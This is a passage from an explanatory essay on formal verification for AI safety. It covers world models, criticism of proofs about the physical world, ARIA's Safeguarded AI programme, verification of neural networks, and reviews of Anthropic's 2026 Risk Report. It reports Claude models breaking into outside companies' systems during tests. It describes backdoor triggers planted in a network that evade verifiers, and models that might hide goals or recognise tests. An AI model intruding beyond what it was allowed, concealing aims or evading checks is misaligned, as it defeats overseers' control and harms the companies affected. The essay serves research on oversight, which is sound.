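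One remedy is to use a more cautious model. The tank's certificate already covers any probability of a rise up to 1/4, so nobody needs to know the exact value. But if the model also allowed for day-long storms, the risk of overflow could exceed the 2% limit. No certificate could then meet that limit, so the verifier would remain sound but approve nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup when observations contradict the model. For the tank, a sensor could detect heavy inflow and open an emergency drain. This helps if the sensor detects the inflow early enough and the drain has been proved able to handle it.

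False assumptions about an AI's surroundings have already caused incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A proof that assumed the tests were isolated would have guaranteed nothing about the models' behavior. It was also difficult to find out where the assumption had failed. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, did not include those from the fourth incident, and the company later searched about 481 million.

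### Can people model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. One of his examples is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

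Dickson's other main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of a real body to start from, and mapping just one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

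One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a harder task than the one proposed, which was to build machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine that only has to refuse a fixed list of sequences doesn't need a model of the body. The 2024 paper offers this restricted machine as an early goal, but in another of its examples an AI verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's argument is strong against verifying that risk but doesn't affect the restricted machine.

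Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered Dickson in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His best point is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. This resembles accepting only programs without loops, which achieves soundness by excluding many workable designs. Omohundro also argues that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, but this helps less because nobody can calculate a city's behaviour from particle physics. Another participant pointed out that engineers use separate approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, often based on measurements rather than derived from deeper laws.

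The same discussion includes the objection that, even if physics were no obstacle, it would be much easier to state what a system should do than to list everything it must not damage. A program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. But a proof that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would need a specification covering every way the rest of the internet might break.

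Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as the tank model does with $\varepsilon$, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. That works only if people can estimate the uncertainty, which was the hard part for the tank. Another reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are at least written down. This is the best reason for the approach, because a regulator can challenge a written assumption, though the assumption may still be false.

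They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might choose, while an AI with a harmful plan only has to predict the results of that plan and can correct it along the way.

Dickson also points out that a buyer can check a proof about a DNA machine but can't easily tell whether the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Cryptographic proofs like Sable's can show which model generated a text, but they can't reveal a hidden change to a machine's wiring.

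Supporters also want such guarantees for reasons beyond safety engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues expect written specifications to let the public debate how much risk to accept, and certificates to help countries that don't trust one another reach agreements, much as inspections made nuclear treaties possible. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, supports verified software but argues that it can't replace other safety work, partly because developers who built only verified tools would lose out to those who built generally capable AI.

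### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest test of these ideas described here, Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that first checks the AI's actions against a specification.

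In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency, which had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, was cancelling the competition. Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding.

Ammann, the new programme director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA has moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Its first area of application is cybersecurity.

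Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because people can describe a program and the machine it runs on far more exactly than a human body or an economy. In an earlier American military programme, a helicopter with formally verified software components already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Such proofs used to take too much labour for large systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that. One possible demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

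The programme still aims to reach energy, transport and medical devices before it ends in late 2027. It changed direction because of AI progress and politics, not because an attempt to model the physical world had failed, so the change doesn't show whether Dickson is right. However, the new priorities are close to what Dickson thought formal verification could do.

For physical systems, Ammann's plan relies partly on certificates like the tank's score. A power grid has too many states for people to write the score by hand, so an AI would train a neural network to compute it. The verifier would then have to prove that the network satisfies the necessary inequalities in every relevant state.

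### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers already prove some properties of neural networks. Most often, the verifier takes one image and tries to prove that no small change to it, such as altering each pixel's brightness by at most 0.1, can change the class a network assigns to it.

A simple method computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network answers "7" rather than "1" whenever $2a-b$ is positive, where $a$ and $b$ are the brightness of two pixels. If $a$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2a-b$ is between 0.5 and 1.1, so the network answers "7" for every image whose two pixels fall in those ranges.

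Working with ranges can make the computed range wider than the true one. If $a$ lies in a range of width 0.2, the method gives $a-a$ a range from −0.2 to 0.2, though the answer is always 0. This excess grows over many layers, and the verifier fails to prove things that are true. Better methods track how the quantities depend on one another or split the range into smaller pieces. But exact verification is NP-complete for common types of network, so no known method is fast in every case.

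Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found a different weakness. The proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while computers round. In standard 64-bit arithmetic,

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1 .$$

The left-hand sum loses the 1 because the computer can't store $2^{53}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{53}$. The order of addition can depend on the processor, the software and even how many images the computer handles at once.

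Szász and colleagues used such sums as hidden triggers in a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that planted behaviour appears only under particular numerical conditions. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked normally when it received ten at once.

They then ran ten verifier set-ups on 100 images to see whether each would notice that the network was unsafe.

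| What triggers the planted behaviour | Set-ups that missed it | Did it appear in the deployments tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bits | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 | No |

All of these verifiers use methods that researchers had considered sound. Somebody has to plant this behaviour deliberately, so the result doesn't suggest that it is common in ordinary networks. But a sound verifier is supposed to work even against a deliberate attacker. Developers could solve the problem by committing to specific hardware, precision and order of operations, then verifying exactly that calculation. They would lose some speed and would have to verify the network again for different hardware.

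The network in these tests had about 166,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Size remains a serious limit, although the experiment didn't test how large a network the tools can handle. Ammann acknowledges in a 2026 plan that directly proving a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be impractical.

Verifying a larger network would also require a more useful property to prove. "Small changes to this image don't change its label" is easy to write as an inequality, but there is no similar inequality for "this model's advice is harmless".

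### Aims that nobody can specify

Many people's greatest worry about advanced AI is that a model might pursue goals its developers didn't intend, perhaps while hiding them. A verifier for such misaligned goals would need a specification of what they are and how they show up inside a network, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a narrower rule, that a model must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Checking even that rule would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical.

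In place of a proof, developers assemble evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. The argument combines several claims:

- The models probably can't do much harm without people noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and tests of the current models.
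- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in a way Anthropic knew about, or only in certain situations.

Anthropic also lists ways this could be wrong. The models might be more capable of covert action than it believes, or might recognise tests more often. Either problem would weaken several claims at once, because a model that recognised a test could hide its abilities as well as its aims.

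Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in October for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

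The review was itself limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

This is an evaluation of particular models by people using whatever evidence they can get, and it is much weaker than a verifier's guarantee. The reviewers had no fixed procedure that would have rejected a misaligned model, and nobody can calculate the chance that they were wrong. The main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a November assessment with far more access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning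 threshold for automating AI research.
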